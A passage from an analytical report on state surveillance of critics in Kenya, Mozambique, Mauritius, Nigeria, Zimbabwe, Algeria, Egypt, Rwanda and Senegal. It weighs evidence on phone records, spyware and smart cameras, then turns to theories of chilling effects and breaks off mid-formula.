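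Survivors describe similar interrogations. Joshua Okayo, a student leader who had spoken out on X and TikTok, said men forced him into a car outside his home the day after the crowd entered parliament. They held him for two days, beat him and asked who was financing the protests. Aslam Longton, a protest leader in the town of Kitengela, disappeared with his brother Jamil for about a month that August, and his captors also repeatedly asked about funding. Jamil said a local security official had earlier warned him to make his brother stop protesting. Bernard Kavuli, a student who disappeared in December, swore in an affidavit that his captors questioned him about his posts on X and told him their job was to protect the presidency.

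The best placed witness is Justin Muturi, who was attorney general when hooded gunmen seized his son Leslie in central Nairobi in June 2024. Muturi said he went to see Ruto, who phoned the head of the National Intelligence Service, learned that the service was holding Leslie and ordered his release. An hour later Leslie called to say he was free. Muturi made this public in January 2025, while he was a cabinet minister, and lost his post two months later. In his New Year address, Ruto had already acknowledged "excessive and extrajudicial actions" by security officers. These statements are good evidence of who carried out abductions, but they do not show how the abductors found people.

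### Threats and paid campaigns online

Amnesty's researchers held interviews and focus groups with 31 human rights defenders aged 18 to 28, in person in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kisumu in March 2025 and online between February and September. Seven older activists also contributed. The researchers collected posts on X and mapped the accounts that took part in coordinated campaigns. All 31 young people had joined the 2024 protests, so they could describe what protesters gave up afterwards, but their interviews cannot show how many other young Kenyans were too frightened to join.

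Nine of the 31 received violent threats online during the 2024 protests. Police had held "Mariam" (Amnesty changed her name) in secret for two nights. She said someone sent her the name, age and school class of her child, and the number plate of the school bus. She moved the child to another school. Young women also described misogynistic abuse and fake pornographic images their attackers had made with AI.

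"John", who runs campaigns on X for political and commercial clients, told Amnesty that he belongs to a group of about 20 people who organise through WhatsApp and try to push the government's messages into Kenya's top five trends. A campaign costs 25,000 to 50,000 shillings a day ($190 to $390), or about $10 to $20 per person if the group shares the money equally. During large protests they created rival hashtags, countering #RutoMustGo with #RutoMustGoOn. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, said the research "proves" that state-sponsored trolls and paid networks drive the campaigns. John's account and the matching posts are good evidence that people are paid to do this, but proving that the state pays them would take something like a contract or a bank record.

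Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, replied that the government "does not sanction harassment, or violence against any citizen" and that officers who break the law are individually responsible. The intelligence service said it was aware of the allegations and would advise the relevant authorities of its findings. X, where Amnesty found that posts inciting violence had stayed up for months, did not reply.

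### Police access to phone records

In October 2024, Nation Africa's *How Kenyan police use mobile phones to track, capture suspects* reported that security agencies had for years had "virtually unfettered access" to customers' call and location data. The location is that of the mast the phone used for each call or text. Police need a court order to get these records, but Safaricom employees and police officers told the newspaper that police could easily get them without a formal process, through a team of officers attached to the company's headquarters.

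Current and former officers also said that Safaricom could track a phone in real time. A member of a paramilitary unit said that phone masts give officers an approximate area, a sensor brings them to within about 10 metres of the phone, and they then get out of their vehicles and surround the place.

A British company, Neural Technologies, had meanwhile built a prototype that its staff jokingly called "Find my Friends". It mapped one phone's movements and picked out other phones that moved the same way. At a protest, such a tool could identify an organiser's companions without cameras. The newspaper saw the prototype demonstrated with Safaricom's database, but did not report that police had put the tool into service.

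The newspaper examined in detail the disappearances of two South Sudanese activists from Nairobi in 2017 and of a terrorism suspect in 2021, all before the 2024 protests. The investigation is therefore evidence of what police could do and had done before the protests, which makes it reasonable to suspect them of doing it again.

It also found that when a court asks for phone records in a disappearance, police officers at Safaricom extract them, even if other officers are the suspects. In the 2017 case, records from around the time one of the men vanished lacked the masts' identification numbers, and two British forensic experts found the gaps suspicious. In later cases, phone records might show which phones travelled with an abducted protester, but only if the officers hand them over intact.

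Safaricom denied the allegations in a statement that appears in Business and Human Rights Centre's *Safaricom public response to allegations of sharing customer information*. The company said that it released data only under a court order, that call records are created after a call ends and "do not show any live location", and that it had hired Neural Technologies to detect fraud.

The two accounts of the software overlap, but they disagree about who had access. A former project manager at Neural Technologies told the newspaper that the fraud system already held every call record, so Safaricom had asked whether police could connect to it. Safaricom said that outsiders had no access. The Kenya Human Rights Commission (KHRC), a campaign group, complained in its *Open letter to Safaricom PLC on alleged breaches of customers’ data privacy* that Safaricom had ignored key findings.

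Safaricom's position was looser when it replied to Amnesty a year later. Its lawyers wrote that access required "appropriate legal instruments" or "other clearly defined circumstances permitted by law", wording that could allow access without a court order. They repeated that Safaricom's systems were not designed to track anyone's live location. That claim contradicts what the officers said, and an independent audit of the access logs could show who is right. In July 2025, rights groups asked Vodacom, a major shareholder, for an independent assessment. Safaricom gave Amnesty no indication that it had investigated the allegations itself. It had withdrawn its advertising from the newspaper's owner, which its lawyers called a commercial decision and not a punishment.

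A court case has since provided stronger evidence. Prosecutors accused David Mokaya, a university student, of posting a misleading picture of a funeral procession that referred to Ruto. In September 2025 a police officer stationed at Safaricom testified that police had no court order when they traced Mokaya's phone and estimated its position from several masts. He said he had not known they needed an order. The court acquitted Mokaya in February 2026 because of gaps in the evidence and criticised police for examining his devices without a valid order, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *2 years after brutal protests & 1 year ahead of elections* (2026).

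The officer's testimony about a critic of the president is in the strongest grade of evidence, but it covers only one case, which began with a post on X rather than a march. Safaricom told Amnesty that it could not comment while the case was before the court.

### Spyware and copied phones

Police arrested four film-makers on 2 May 2025 and accused them of helping to make *Blood Parliament*, a BBC documentary about the killing of protesters. The BBC said they had not worked on it. Officers released them the next day but kept their phones until 10 July. Citizen Lab later found FlexiSPY on two of the phones, according to CPJ's *Spyware installed on Kenyan filmmakers’ phones in police custody* (2025). This commercial spyware can read messages, record calls and listen through the phone's microphone.

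Installing the spyware requires physical access to the phone, and the times of installation strongly implicate the police. HapaKenya's *DCI accused of installing spyware on devices* (2025) reports that the spyware was installed on the two phones one minute apart on 21 May, when the phones had been in police custody for 19 days. The police and the interior ministry did not immediately reply to CPJ, a press freedom group.

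Police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027, on 19 July 2025 and seized his devices. When they returned his Samsung phone in September, it no longer required a password, although he said he had never given them one. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) found traces, dating from about 20 and 21 July, of an extraction tool made by the Israeli company Cellebrite. The tool copies what is on a phone, potentially including messages, files and passwords, but unlike spyware, it does not remain on the phone to monitor the owner. Cellebrite did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre asked about the allegation.

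The forensic findings are strong evidence that police intruded on critics' phones, but they don't explain how officers located Mwangi or the film-makers, because police already had the devices when the intrusions took place. What officers find on a phone can still lead them to other people. Several of the young activists told Amnesty that their captors had used threats or violence to get into their phones. If a phone's owner belonged to a protest group on WhatsApp, unlocking it could expose every member.

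### What fear made activists stop doing

Every young person in Amnesty's study had changed how they posted online. Some avoided certain topics or chose their words more carefully, and Amnesty also describes young people leaving platforms. "Monica", who campaigns on children's rights and climate change, said that since the abductions a young activist "can't just post" something even if it is true.

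Fear affected street protest too. A 23-year-old TikTok commentator said turnout had fallen as the abductions increased, which she saw as a sign of "how much fear had now entered people". A member of a Nairobi focus group said people no longer wanted public attention. Parents and friends were pressing many activists to stop. Others carried on, and several thought a large following might protect them because the public would demand their release.

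Some protesters avoided Safaricom's network. Others switched to basic phones that handle only calls and text messages, in the mistaken belief that these were harder to track. Such phones still connect to masts, and because they cannot run encrypted messaging apps, they made the protesters' messages easier to intercept.

These are direct accounts of a chilling effect. In the passages on surveillance and fear, however, the activists Amnesty quotes talk about posts, phones and abductions, not street cameras. The abductions probably frightened them most. Kenyan police had used cameras and phone records for years before 2024, but the interviewees say the mood changed when outspoken people began to disappear.

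### From surveillance to abduction

According to CMS, the 2026 IDS report states that Kenyan activists were under surveillance during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and that several were later abducted. Some parts of this claim have much better support than others.

| Step | Best evidence | Does it involve cameras? |
|---|---|---|
| The state could film the protests | Safaricom's description of the camera system | Yes |
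| Police monitored critics | Testimony in Mokaya's case, and spyware on the film-makers' phones | No |
| State agents abducted protesters | Muturi's account, survivors' testimony and Ruto's partial admission | No |
| Monitoring led the abductors to their victims | Activists' suspicions, and calls that Kavuli received before he disappeared | No |

The evidence is weakest for the last step, the use of phone data to find the people who were abducted. Kavuli received suspicious calls on the day he disappeared, and Amnesty suggests that his captors may have rung to generate location data. This is technically plausible, because an answered call creates a new record of the mast a phone is using. But his affidavit cannot show who was calling, or whether anyone looked up the record. Many activists believe that Safaricom's data led the abductors to their colleagues, and Mokaya's case makes this easier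 to believe. No phone record or official's testimony has confirmed it for a particular abduction.

Abductors would also have had little need for facial recognition to identify many of their targets. Okayo and others had put their own names and faces on social media, where police could identify them without searching any footage. Officers could have found out where they lived from the SIM register, a university's records or an informer. The security official who warned Jamil Longton evidently knew who his brother was. Otsieno Namwaya, who investigates police abuses in Kenya for Human Rights Watch, said officers spent months trying to reach him through people he knew before they surrounded his house in August 2025 and took photographs.

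Cameras might have helped police to identify less prominent protesters or follow a car across Nairobi. Amnesty mentions allegations that facial recognition contributed to arrests, but its account of surveillance names no protester whom police identified with it. Amnesty bases its call for Nairobi to stop using the technology on the risk it poses. Wakabi did not include Kenya when he told CIVICUS where governments were using facial recognition against critics.

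The claim about Kenya is therefore well supported if "surveillance" includes using phone data and monitoring social media. But in a report on smart-city cameras, many readers will take it to mean that cameras led to the abductions, and there is no good evidence for that. Cameras could even help the victims if, for example, a police camera recorded the vehicle of the gunmen who seized Leslie Muturi in central Nairobi and the footage helped to identify them.

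### New laws and more cameras

Kenyan courts have restricted some of the laws that police used against online critics. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down two sections of the 2018 cybercrime act that made it a crime to publish false information. The judges found them so broad that they could cover satire, opinion and journalists' mistakes. They upheld the offence of cyber harassment, which police have also used against bloggers and activists. In October 2025 parliament had raised the maximum penalty for that offence to 10 years in prison, but the High Court suspended key parts of the amendment a week after Ruto signed it.

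Other measures would extend monitoring. A report that Ruto submitted to parliament showed that the government was working on a legal framework for policing the internet. In January 2026, civil society groups objected to the government's plan for a digital intelligence unit. In June, parliament approved a national cybersecurity agency, which the government says it needs because attacks on public institutions and businesses are growing. Critics fear the agency's broad mandate, particularly with an election due in 2027.

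Some prosecutions of protesters failed because they lacked basic evidence. In April 2026 a court in Ngong, outside Nairobi, acquitted 50 people whom police had accused over the June 2024 protests, because the prosecution had produced no witnesses.

On 25 June 2026, the second anniversary of the storming of parliament, police relied mainly on roadblocks. They closed the major highways into Nairobi overnight and kept most protesters out of the city centre, the area with the most cameras. CIVICUS Monitor reports at least 355 arrests that day. Six people who went missing after the protest turned up around the city with signs of torture. The day before the protest, police had arrested the activist Bob Njagi in Kitengela after a video circulated of him urging young people to march. A court later allowed them to search his phone.

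That same month, the government announced plans to install more cameras in Nairobi, Mombasa, Nakuru, Nyeri, Kisumu and Eldoret, and to connect them to command centres for live monitoring (Ngugi, 2026, *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club*). If contractors finish the work in time, police will be able to watch protests in all six places during the 2027 election campaign.

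## Reported uses in the eight other countries

Ugandan police announced in 2020 that they were using facial recognition to find protesters. The evidence from Algeria, Egypt, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and Zimbabwe is much weaker. IDS's announcement and Wakabi's interview with CIVICUS contain specific allegations of political targeting in only two of these countries, Mozambique and Zimbabwe, and neither includes the name of anyone police used a camera to find. Several of the eight governments face better-supported allegations about phones, spyware or internet shutdowns. In Mozambique, Mauritius and Nigeria, many of the cameras apparently did not work.

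### Mozambique's cameras and the phone-tapping system

In 2016 white metal poles with cameras on top appeared in the streets of Maputo, Mozambique's capital, and neighbouring Matola. Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016) relays the newspaper Canal de Moçambique's finding that the government had ordered 450 cameras from Msumbiji Investment Limited without considering other offers. The company belonged to a son of former president Armando Guebuza and had subcontracted the work to ZTE. Mozambique's procurement law allows exceptions for national security, so skipping a tender may have been legal, but the family connection was an obvious conflict of interest.

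The cameras came with a system for intercepting private communications. Nhanale and Nhamirre's *Surveillance as a mechanism of political control in Mozambique* describes a 2014 ZTE project to tap phones, monitor social networks and read texts, emails and messages on WhatsApp and Viber. WhatsApp began encrypting all its messages in 2016, so the system may have lost access to them at about the time the cameras were installed.

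The presidency's military office bought the interception system between 2012 and 2014 for about $140 million, according to Global Voices' *The Government of Mozambique is “Spying on its Citizens”, According to @Verdade* (2016). That is close to IDS's figure of $147 million for Mozambique. IDS describes its total as spending on facial recognition and car tracking, but much of the Mozambican money may have gone on phone tapping, which would explain why the country appears to have paid $327,000 per camera.

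Officials said little about the project. João Matlombe, who was responsible for transport in Maputo's city government, said the cameras were meant to reduce crime but that the city had not designed the scheme. A police spokesman said it did not belong to the police. The interior minister, Basílio Monteiro, acknowledged that it was the government's but did not explain the cost or name the companies. *Como fortalecer a segurança pública em Moçambique* (Franze, Maloa and Maloa, 2022) reports these answers and argues that cameras could help Mozambique's police solve violent crimes.

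In late 2019 Franze and colleagues interviewed ten duty officers at police stations in Maputo and Matola. One inspector said the cameras did not work because of a dispute over whether a private company or the state should run them. Another described high-quality ZTE equipment that could film at night, record sound and store the material for 90 days, but said it was not operating. His quoted description does not mention facial recognition.

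The officers wanted working cameras to help them investigate murders and kidnappings, so they had no obvious reason to invent the fault. But the intelligence service could have been watching footage that never reached the police stations, without the officers knowing.

The cameras had still not stopped the kidnappings by January 2024. *Estado moçambicano está a fazer pouco ou nada para combater os raptos* (2024), by the Mozambican human rights group CDD, complained of two kidnappings and two attempts within a month in Maputo, despite the expensive cameras and the police officers posted on nearly every main road. The kidnappers wore no disguises, either because they knew the cameras were broken or because they did not expect anyone to act on the pictures.

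### What camera locations can prove

Mozambique's cameras are in places where the political opposition is concentrated, according to IDS's announcement, carried by IPS. Wakabi told CIVICUS that this suggests "targeted rather than neutral surveillance".

The inspector who blamed the dispute also said the cameras were on Maputo's main avenues, including 24 de Julho, Eduardo Mondlane and Julius Nyerere, on the seafront road, and on National Road 4, which leads to South Africa. Nhanale and Nhamirre add parts of National Road 1, the main route north. Cameras meant for managing traffic might have been put in the same places. Avenida Julius Nyerere also runs through Polana, a wealthy district with many embassies, where a government might want cameras for reasons unrelated to the opposition.

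The choice of cities doesn't fit the theory of political targeting very well. In 2016 an opposition party, the MDM, governed Beira, Quelimane and Nampula, three of the largest cities outside the capital region. The 450 cameras went to Maputo and Matola, both governed by Frelimo, Mozambique's ruling party since independence in 1975. But the opposition had considerable support there too. Its candidate in Maputo's 2013 municipal election, Venâncio Mondlane, won about 40 per cent of the vote, and he became Frelimo's main challenger for the presidency in 2024.

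The government also had a political reason to watch Maputo that had little to do with votes. Nhanale and Nhamirre link its decision to require SIM card registration to demonstrations in the city in 2008, 2010 and 2013, which people publicised by text message. Officials who wanted to identify the people spreading these messages might also have wanted pictures of the crowds.

How much the locations prove depends on where the cameras would have gone without any political motive. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of finding most of them in opposition areas if the government is targeting its opponents, and a 70 per cent chance if it is simply following the traffic. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should then put the probability of political targeting at:

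0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56

The camera locations would have raised the probability only from 50 to 56 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the result would be similar wherever opposition supporters live mainly in busy urban areas. If placing cameras by traffic alone would put most of them in opposition areas only 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation would give 90 per cent, and the locations would be strong evidence.

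Crime is a serious alternative explanation in Maputo. Franze and colleagues cite police figures of nine kidnappings in Maputo and two in Matola in 2012, rising to 29 and eight in 2013. The government was buying the ZTE system at the time, and the kidnappers often used the main avenues. Population density matters too, because a camera on a crowded street records more activity, including crime. Installers also need electricity and data cables, which are easier to find along a main road than in a poor suburb.

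A researcher could test these explanations with a map of the cameras, traffic counts, crime records and the results from each polling station. Suppose an opposition district has 90 cameras and 45 busy junctions, while a district loyal to Frelimo has 30 cameras and 15 busy junctions. Both have two cameras per busy junction, so traffic could explain the difference. If both districts had 45 busy junctions, the researcher would have to compare crime and the number of public buildings before concluding that the difference was political.

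Installation dates would also help, since cameras that went up in 2016 can't have been a response to how people voted in 2024. If the government added cameras to a district soon after it swung to the opposition, and not to similar districts that stayed loyal, targeting would be much more likely. A camera away from any main road that points at the entrance to a party office would also be hard to explain as traffic monitoring.

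The best evidence that the original 450 cameras had a political purpose is how the government bought them. The presidency's military office acquired the interception system that the cameras came with, and the police said the project was not theirs, which makes an ordinary crime-fighting scheme less likely. This doesn't show that anyone searched the footage for opposition supporters, and the officers interviewed in 2019 did not believe there was any footage to search.

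### Phones and informers in Mozambique since 2024

Frelimo's victory in Mozambique's October 2024 election set off three months of protests in which more than 300 people died, most of them killed by the security forces. Amnesty International's *Protest Under Attack* (2025) examined violations by those forces and whether internet providers had cut people off from information. Neither the authorities nor the companies had responded to its findings when it was published.

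The repression continued after the protests. RFI's *Mozambique police accused of using spy networks to pursue government critics* comes from a 2026 investigation by ten media organisations, based on nearly 100 interviews. Amilcar Francisco, an activist in the opposition party Anamola, said men forced him into an unmarked car that April and beat him with iron bars on waste ground. He said he recognised one of them as a member of Sernic, the national criminal investigation service. Francisco believes an informer in his party betrayed him.

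Borges Nhamirre, a security researcher, told RFI that Sernic tracks people down partly through telecommunications surveillance. The other main source of information is people, such as the neighbourhood chiefs whom residents must tell when they move house. Several sources said these chiefs always come from Frelimo, and one chief admitted that he sometimes passed information to the authorities. Nhamirre also co-wrote the chapter on the ZTE system, so his two accounts of phone surveillance do not independently confirm each other.

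Francisco's testimony is stronger evidence of the beating than of how the men found him. The chief's admission supports the general claim about informers, but not their involvement in Francisco's case. Court documents suggest that phones were also a source of information. Prosecutors charged one man over WhatsApp posts that had allegedly recruited young people for violent demonstrations, and based their case against another partly on telephone conversations. Neither Sernic nor the government replied to the journalists.

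Cameras may become more important in Mozambique. In June 2026 the government approved a new traffic code that provides for road cameras "exclusively for traffic monitoring and enforcement", according to Xinhua's *Mozambique moves to introduce points-based driver's licenses and road surveillance cameras* (2026). The government had not announced a budget or a date. If the limit is in the code itself, a defence lawyer could use it to object when police identify marchers from the footage, but her objection would be much weaker if the limit were only a spokesman's promise.

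### Mauritius

Mauritius has a far larger network for its size, but the police have been unable to produce pictures from it. Huawei's system there, which the government launched in December 2019, was to have 4,000 cameras capable of recognising faces and number plates, a command centre and seven smaller centres. *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?* (Kasenally, 2022) reports that only 2,760 of the cameras were fully operational. Members of parliament and others told Kasenally that when they asked the police for footage of crimes in their constituencies, the police said that the cameras were not working or that they could not get the images. The cameras also allegedly recorded nothing about the suspicious death of a ruling party agent in 2020.

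Some of the cameras may not have been working, as about 30 per cent were not yet fully operational. But officials who control a camera network can also abuse it by withholding footage that would embarrass them. A record of each camera's faults and of every request for images would show whether the cameras had failed or officials had withheld footage. Outsiders cannot see such records, and the police, Huawei and the state-linked phone company Mauritius Telecom have signed confidentiality clauses.

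Kasenally reports fears that the Mauritian government could use the system to intimidate opponents, but no case in which it did. The fears have some basis, because the data protection act lets the prime minister override its safeguards for national security, defence or public safety, and the authorities had arrested people for anti-government comments online. Police could have identified those people from their posts, without using the system. Murday (2025), in *BRI and Human Security*, studies the Mauritian system alongside Huawei's Ugandan one. Ugandan police said they used their system to look for protesters, but Mauritian police are not known to have said this about theirs.

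Mauritians have objected much more strongly to surveillance of their communications than to the cameras, which caused remarkably little debate outside parliament. In 2021 the telecommunications regulator proposed routing social media traffic through a government server, which would decrypt and archive it. The public sent in more than 1,500 submissions, and the government shelved the plan. In 2022 a scandal broke out over the disclosure that India had intercepted traffic on an undersea internet cable with the Mauritian government's permission. Kasenally attributes the operation to concern about Chinese spying through Huawei's equipment.

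A bigger scandal followed in October 2024, a few weeks before a general election. An anonymous account called Missie Moustass ("Mr Moustache") posted recordings of phone calls by politicians, journalists, lawyers and police officers. The government said someone had used AI to manipulate the recordings. It then ordered internet companies to block social media until after the vote, but withdrew the order within about a day. The governing alliance lost nearly all its seats in the election.

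If the recordings are genuine, someone was intercepting the calls of both government critics and officials. The recordings do not show who did this, and they are unrelated to facial recognition. However, Mauritius Telecom operates both the cameras and a large part of the phone network, so an investigation into who could listen to calls should also examine who could search the camera footage.

### Nigeria

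Nigeria tops the IDS ranking with $470 million, but much of that money may have bought cameras that failed. In 2010 its government signed a $470 million contract with ZTE for a police communications network, including 1,000 cameras each in Abuja and Lagos. China Eximbank lent most of the money. Because the amounts match, this contract probably accounts for nearly all of IDS's Nigerian figure. If so, most of the 10,000 cameras that IDS counts belong to other projects, whose costs are missing from the total.

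The network deteriorated for lack of maintenance, and Nigerian politicians and newspapers have called it a failure for years. In 2022 the finance minister, Zainab Ahmed, told members of parliament that Nigeria was repaying the loan but that she had no information on the state of the cameras. The following year a federal court ordered the government to account for the money. The House of Representatives has also investigated the Abuja scheme.

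A camera network needs electricity, data connections, spare parts and staff, but the loan mainly covers the purchase. Repayments continue even if nobody budgets for repairs. Without working cameras, the police cannot use the system against kidnappers or critics. Nigeria's poor maintenance may have protected some people's privacy, at great public expense. That protection does not extend to newer cameras, including those that individual states have bought, and repairing the old network would put privacy at risk again.

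The authorities also used other methods against critics during the October 2020 protests against SARS, a police unit notorious for violence and extortion. The central bank obtained a court order to freeze the accounts of 20 people and organisations linked to the protests. To identify them, it needed bank records and the names of people who had raised money or spoken publicly, but did not need pictures of the marches.

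On 20 October soldiers fired on protesters at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos, and cameras became part of the dispute over the shooting. The company that ran the toll gate later gave its footage to a judicial panel investigating the shooting. Workers had taken down some of the equipment before the soldiers arrived, which many Nigerians saw as an attempt to hide evidence. The state governor said the workers had removed only number-plate cameras. In this case the protesters wanted more footage, because it could show what the soldiers had done.

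### Zimbabwe

Wakabi told CIVICUS that Zimbabwe's authorities use facial recognition to suppress dissent. IDS's announcement, which IPS had published a month earlier, reports only that government critics and other groups fear being targeted.

Wakabi's answer covers Uganda and Zimbabwe together. The practice he describes, identifying people after protests, closely matches what Ugandan police said in November 2020, but he gives no Zimbabwean example. He may have had one in mind, or the stronger Ugandan evidence may have made the claim about Zimbabwe sound better supported than it is. Until a case is public, his statement about Zimbabwe is an expert's judgement, and the announcement's wording is safer.

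Zimbabweans have good reasons for the fear. In 2018 their government agreed to work with CloudWalk, a facial recognition company from Guangzhou, on a national system that would include airports and railway and bus stations. The agreement reportedly gave the company access to images of Zimbabweans' faces, which it could use to train its software to recognise darker skin. Hikvision has also supplied cameras. Officials said the technology would modernise the country and improve security. IDS found $10 million of spending but could not determine how many smart cameras there were.

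Zimbabwe's authorities have had simpler ways of finding prominent critics. In July 2020 police arrested the journalist Hopewell Chin'ono and charged him with inciting violence through posts, published under his own name, that supported a planned anti-government protest. Later that month, on the eve of the protest, armed men seized a student, Tawanda Muchehiwa, in Bulawayo. Private security cameras filmed them, and the news site ZimLive used the footage to trace one of their vehicles to a car hire company. This is a well-supported Zimbabwean case of street footage being used to identify people, in this instance by journalists trying to find the abductors.

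Several Zimbabwean activists and journalists have told researchers that they fear surveillance. Their accounts could show that this fear changed what they did, even if no officer has ever searched for their faces.

### Algeria

Yosr Jouini, who wrote the Algeria section of the IDS report, has said it is not known whether arrests during the protests of 2019 and 2021 relied on cameras. Of the report's country researchers, she has been the most explicit about the gap in the evidence. Her caution deserves more weight than a general statement that governments use their surveillance systems against dissent, because she looked for Algerian cases.

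The protests, known as the Hirak, began in February 2019 against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's plan to seek a fifth term. He resigned in April, but huge crowds kept marching every week until the pandemic. The marches resumed in February 2021, and police largely ended them in the capital that May. Algiers had a Huawei surveillance system by then, which Ugandan officials had visited in 2017, and IDS counts 5,000 smart cameras in Algeria. Police therefore probably had footage of many marchers.

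Algerian police often didn't need facial recognition to make an arrest. In June 2019 the army chief warned protesters against carrying any flag except Algeria's, and police detained dozens of people with the flag of the Amazigh, or Berber, minority. Officers could see who was carrying one. Prosecutors also brought many cases over Facebook posts. In May 2021 the interior ministry demanded that organisers declare their names, route and slogans in advance, so that it could treat undeclared marches as illegal. Organisers who complied would have given police information that facial recognition might otherwise have provided.

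None of this rules out camera searches. Police could have arrested a flag carrier on the spot and later used footage to identify his friends. But a much better case for investigating the cameras' role would be a person who was detained days after a march and had not posted anything or given her name. Her lawyer could ask the prosecution for the picture police used and the database they searched. If the only photograph came from Facebook, the street cameras probably did not lead police to her.

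### Egypt, Rwanda and Senegal

Egypt's main smart-city project is its new capital, about 45 kilometres east of Cairo. The American company Honeywell announced in 2019 that it would supply the city's security system, with more than 6,000 cameras and software to analyse crowds, traffic and suspicious behaviour. IDS also counts 6,000 smart cameras in Egypt. If these are the same cameras, much of the Egyptian system is American, although Chinese companies have supplied other equipment.

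The government says the system will make the new city safer and easier to manage. Most civil servants and politicians who work there may pass its cameras every day, but the large crowds of the 2011 revolution gathered in central Cairo. Moving the ministries away from central Cairo may protect the government from protest more than the software does. Neither IDS's announcement nor Wakabi's interview mentions a critic whom police identified using the new capital's cameras.

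There is strong evidence that Egypt's government used spyware. In 2023 Citizen Lab examined the phone of Ahmed Tantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president, and found repeated attempts to infect it with Predator spyware. Someone had redirected his mobile internet traffic to deliver it. The researchers attributed the attack to the Egyptian government with high confidence because Egypt was a known Predator customer and the redirection took place inside the country.

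Rwanda is a similar case with fewer cameras. IDS counts 849 and gives no cost. In 2021, Amnesty International found traces of Pegasus, an Israeli spyware product, on the phone of Carine Kanimba, who was campaigning for the release of her father, Paul Rusesabagina. He is the former hotel manager who inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda* and later became an opponent of President Paul Kagame. Rwanda's government denied having Pegasus. Kanimba lives abroad, so cameras in Kigali would have been useless for following her. IDS's announcement contains no specific allegation about Rwanda's cameras. Few cases are known, perhaps partly because it is dangerous to investigate the security services there.

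In Senegal, the arrest of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko in March 2021 led to deadly protests. More followed his conviction in June 2023 and the postponement of the presidential election in February 2024. Security forces arrested hundreds of people. The government had bought 500 cameras, by IDS's count, but the digital measure it openly admitted to was cutting off mobile internet, which it said it did to stop hateful and subversive messages. In May 2025 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that the 2023 shutdowns had violated the rights to free expression and to work.

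In March 2024, parliament passed an amnesty for offences connected with political demonstrations between February 2021 and February 2024. The law freed many detainees, but it also ended prosecutions in which police would have had to explain their evidence. Those trials might have revealed whether police had identified any protesters with cameras. Sonko's ally Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the presidency that month. His government took over the cameras and could have published the police's search records, or confirmed that there were none.

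The table compares the evidence on cameras with that on other tools. "No case named" means that neither IDS's announcement nor Wakabi's interview names anyone whom the authorities used cameras to find.

| Country | Evidence of cameras used against critics | Other tool | Group affected | Evidence for the other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | Inference from location | Phone surveillance and informers | Opposition activists | Testimony, court documents and one chief's admission |
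| Mauritius | No case named | Phone interception | Politicians, journalists and lawyers | Leaked recordings, whose authenticity the government disputed |
| Nigeria | No case named | Bank records | Supporters of the 2020 protests | Court order |
| Zimbabwe | Expert's statement, no case named | Public social media posts | Journalists | Criminal charges |
| Algeria | Unknown, according to Jouini | Public social media posts | Protesters | Criminal charges |
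| Egypt | No case named | Spyware | Opposition politician | Forensic investigation |
| Rwanda | No case named | Spyware | Campaigner abroad | Forensic investigation |
| Senegal | No case named | Internet shutdowns | Protesters and the wider public | Official admission and court ruling |

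## What a chilling effect is and how it can be measured

Showing that cameras have had a chilling effect is harder than showing that police have used them against critics, because the evidence has to be about things people did not do.

### From loyalty oaths to conformity

The term "chilling effect" comes from American law, where the legal scholar Paul Freund first used it in 1951, at the height of the campaign against suspected communists, according to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney 2022). The following year, the US Supreme Court struck down a loyalty oath for public employees because it inhibited individual freedom. In 1964 it rejected an Alabama libel rule that required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people would keep quiet even about true things because they might not be able to prove them in court or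 afford to try.

Frederick Schauer, a constitutional scholar, turned this reasoning into a general theory in 1978. Courts make mistakes, so people who know their speech is lawful still run some risk of punishment. If that risk outweighs what they would gain by speaking, they stay silent. Schauer distinguished this from the benign deterrence of unlawful acts. In his sense, Kampala's cameras have a chilling effect if they keep a peaceful marcher at home, but not if they deter a looter.

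In 2006 and 2007 the privacy scholar Daniel Solove extended the theory to the surveillance programmes that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. People may avoid a lawful activity because they don't want the state to have a record of it, even when they face no threat of legal punishment.

Penney thinks both theories explain too little. He cites research showing that people often don't know the law and seldom weigh pros and cons as Schauer assumed. In his account, people who are unsure how to behave do what seems to be expected of them. They may fall silent, but more often they say or do something acceptable. For example, a civil servant who notices a new camera outside her ministry might skip an opposition march and also start attending the ruling party's rallies. A researcher who counted only the people who stayed away from the march would overlook her attendance at the rallies.

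Kaminski and Witnov had already linked surveillance to conformity in *The Conforming Effect* (2015). Levy, responding to Penney in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, calls Penney's argument persuasive. Penney also predicts that more personal threats have a greater effect. If he is right, a phone call from an officer who knows the civil servant's name should frighten her more than a camera that films everyone.

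### Foucault's prison

The French philosopher Michel Foucault described a similar kind of conformity in the 1970s. His example was the panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching them, so they control their own behaviour in case one is. Street cameras resemble the panopticon in that people can see the camera but cannot tell whether an officer is watching through it.

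*‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reviews several objections to comparing surveillance with Bentham's panopticon. Bentham's prison guard could look into every cell, whereas police watch some people much more closely than others. A market trader and an opposition organiser may pass the same camera in Maputo every morning, but the trader has much less to fear from it. The Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, lists journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims among the groups that have substantially changed how they work and live because of surveillance.

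People also resist. Stevens and colleagues cite research on British activists whom undercover police had targeted. The activists lost opportunities and had to change their plans but did not give up, and the researcher preferred to call them "derailed" rather than chilled. The Kenyan protesters who stopped using Safaricom's network but kept marching are similar. Researchers who asked these protesters only whether surveillance had stopped them from protesting would record no effect.

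### A simple model of the decision to protest

Schauer's theory can be written as a rule for a person deciding whether to join a march. She goes if

B > p × C

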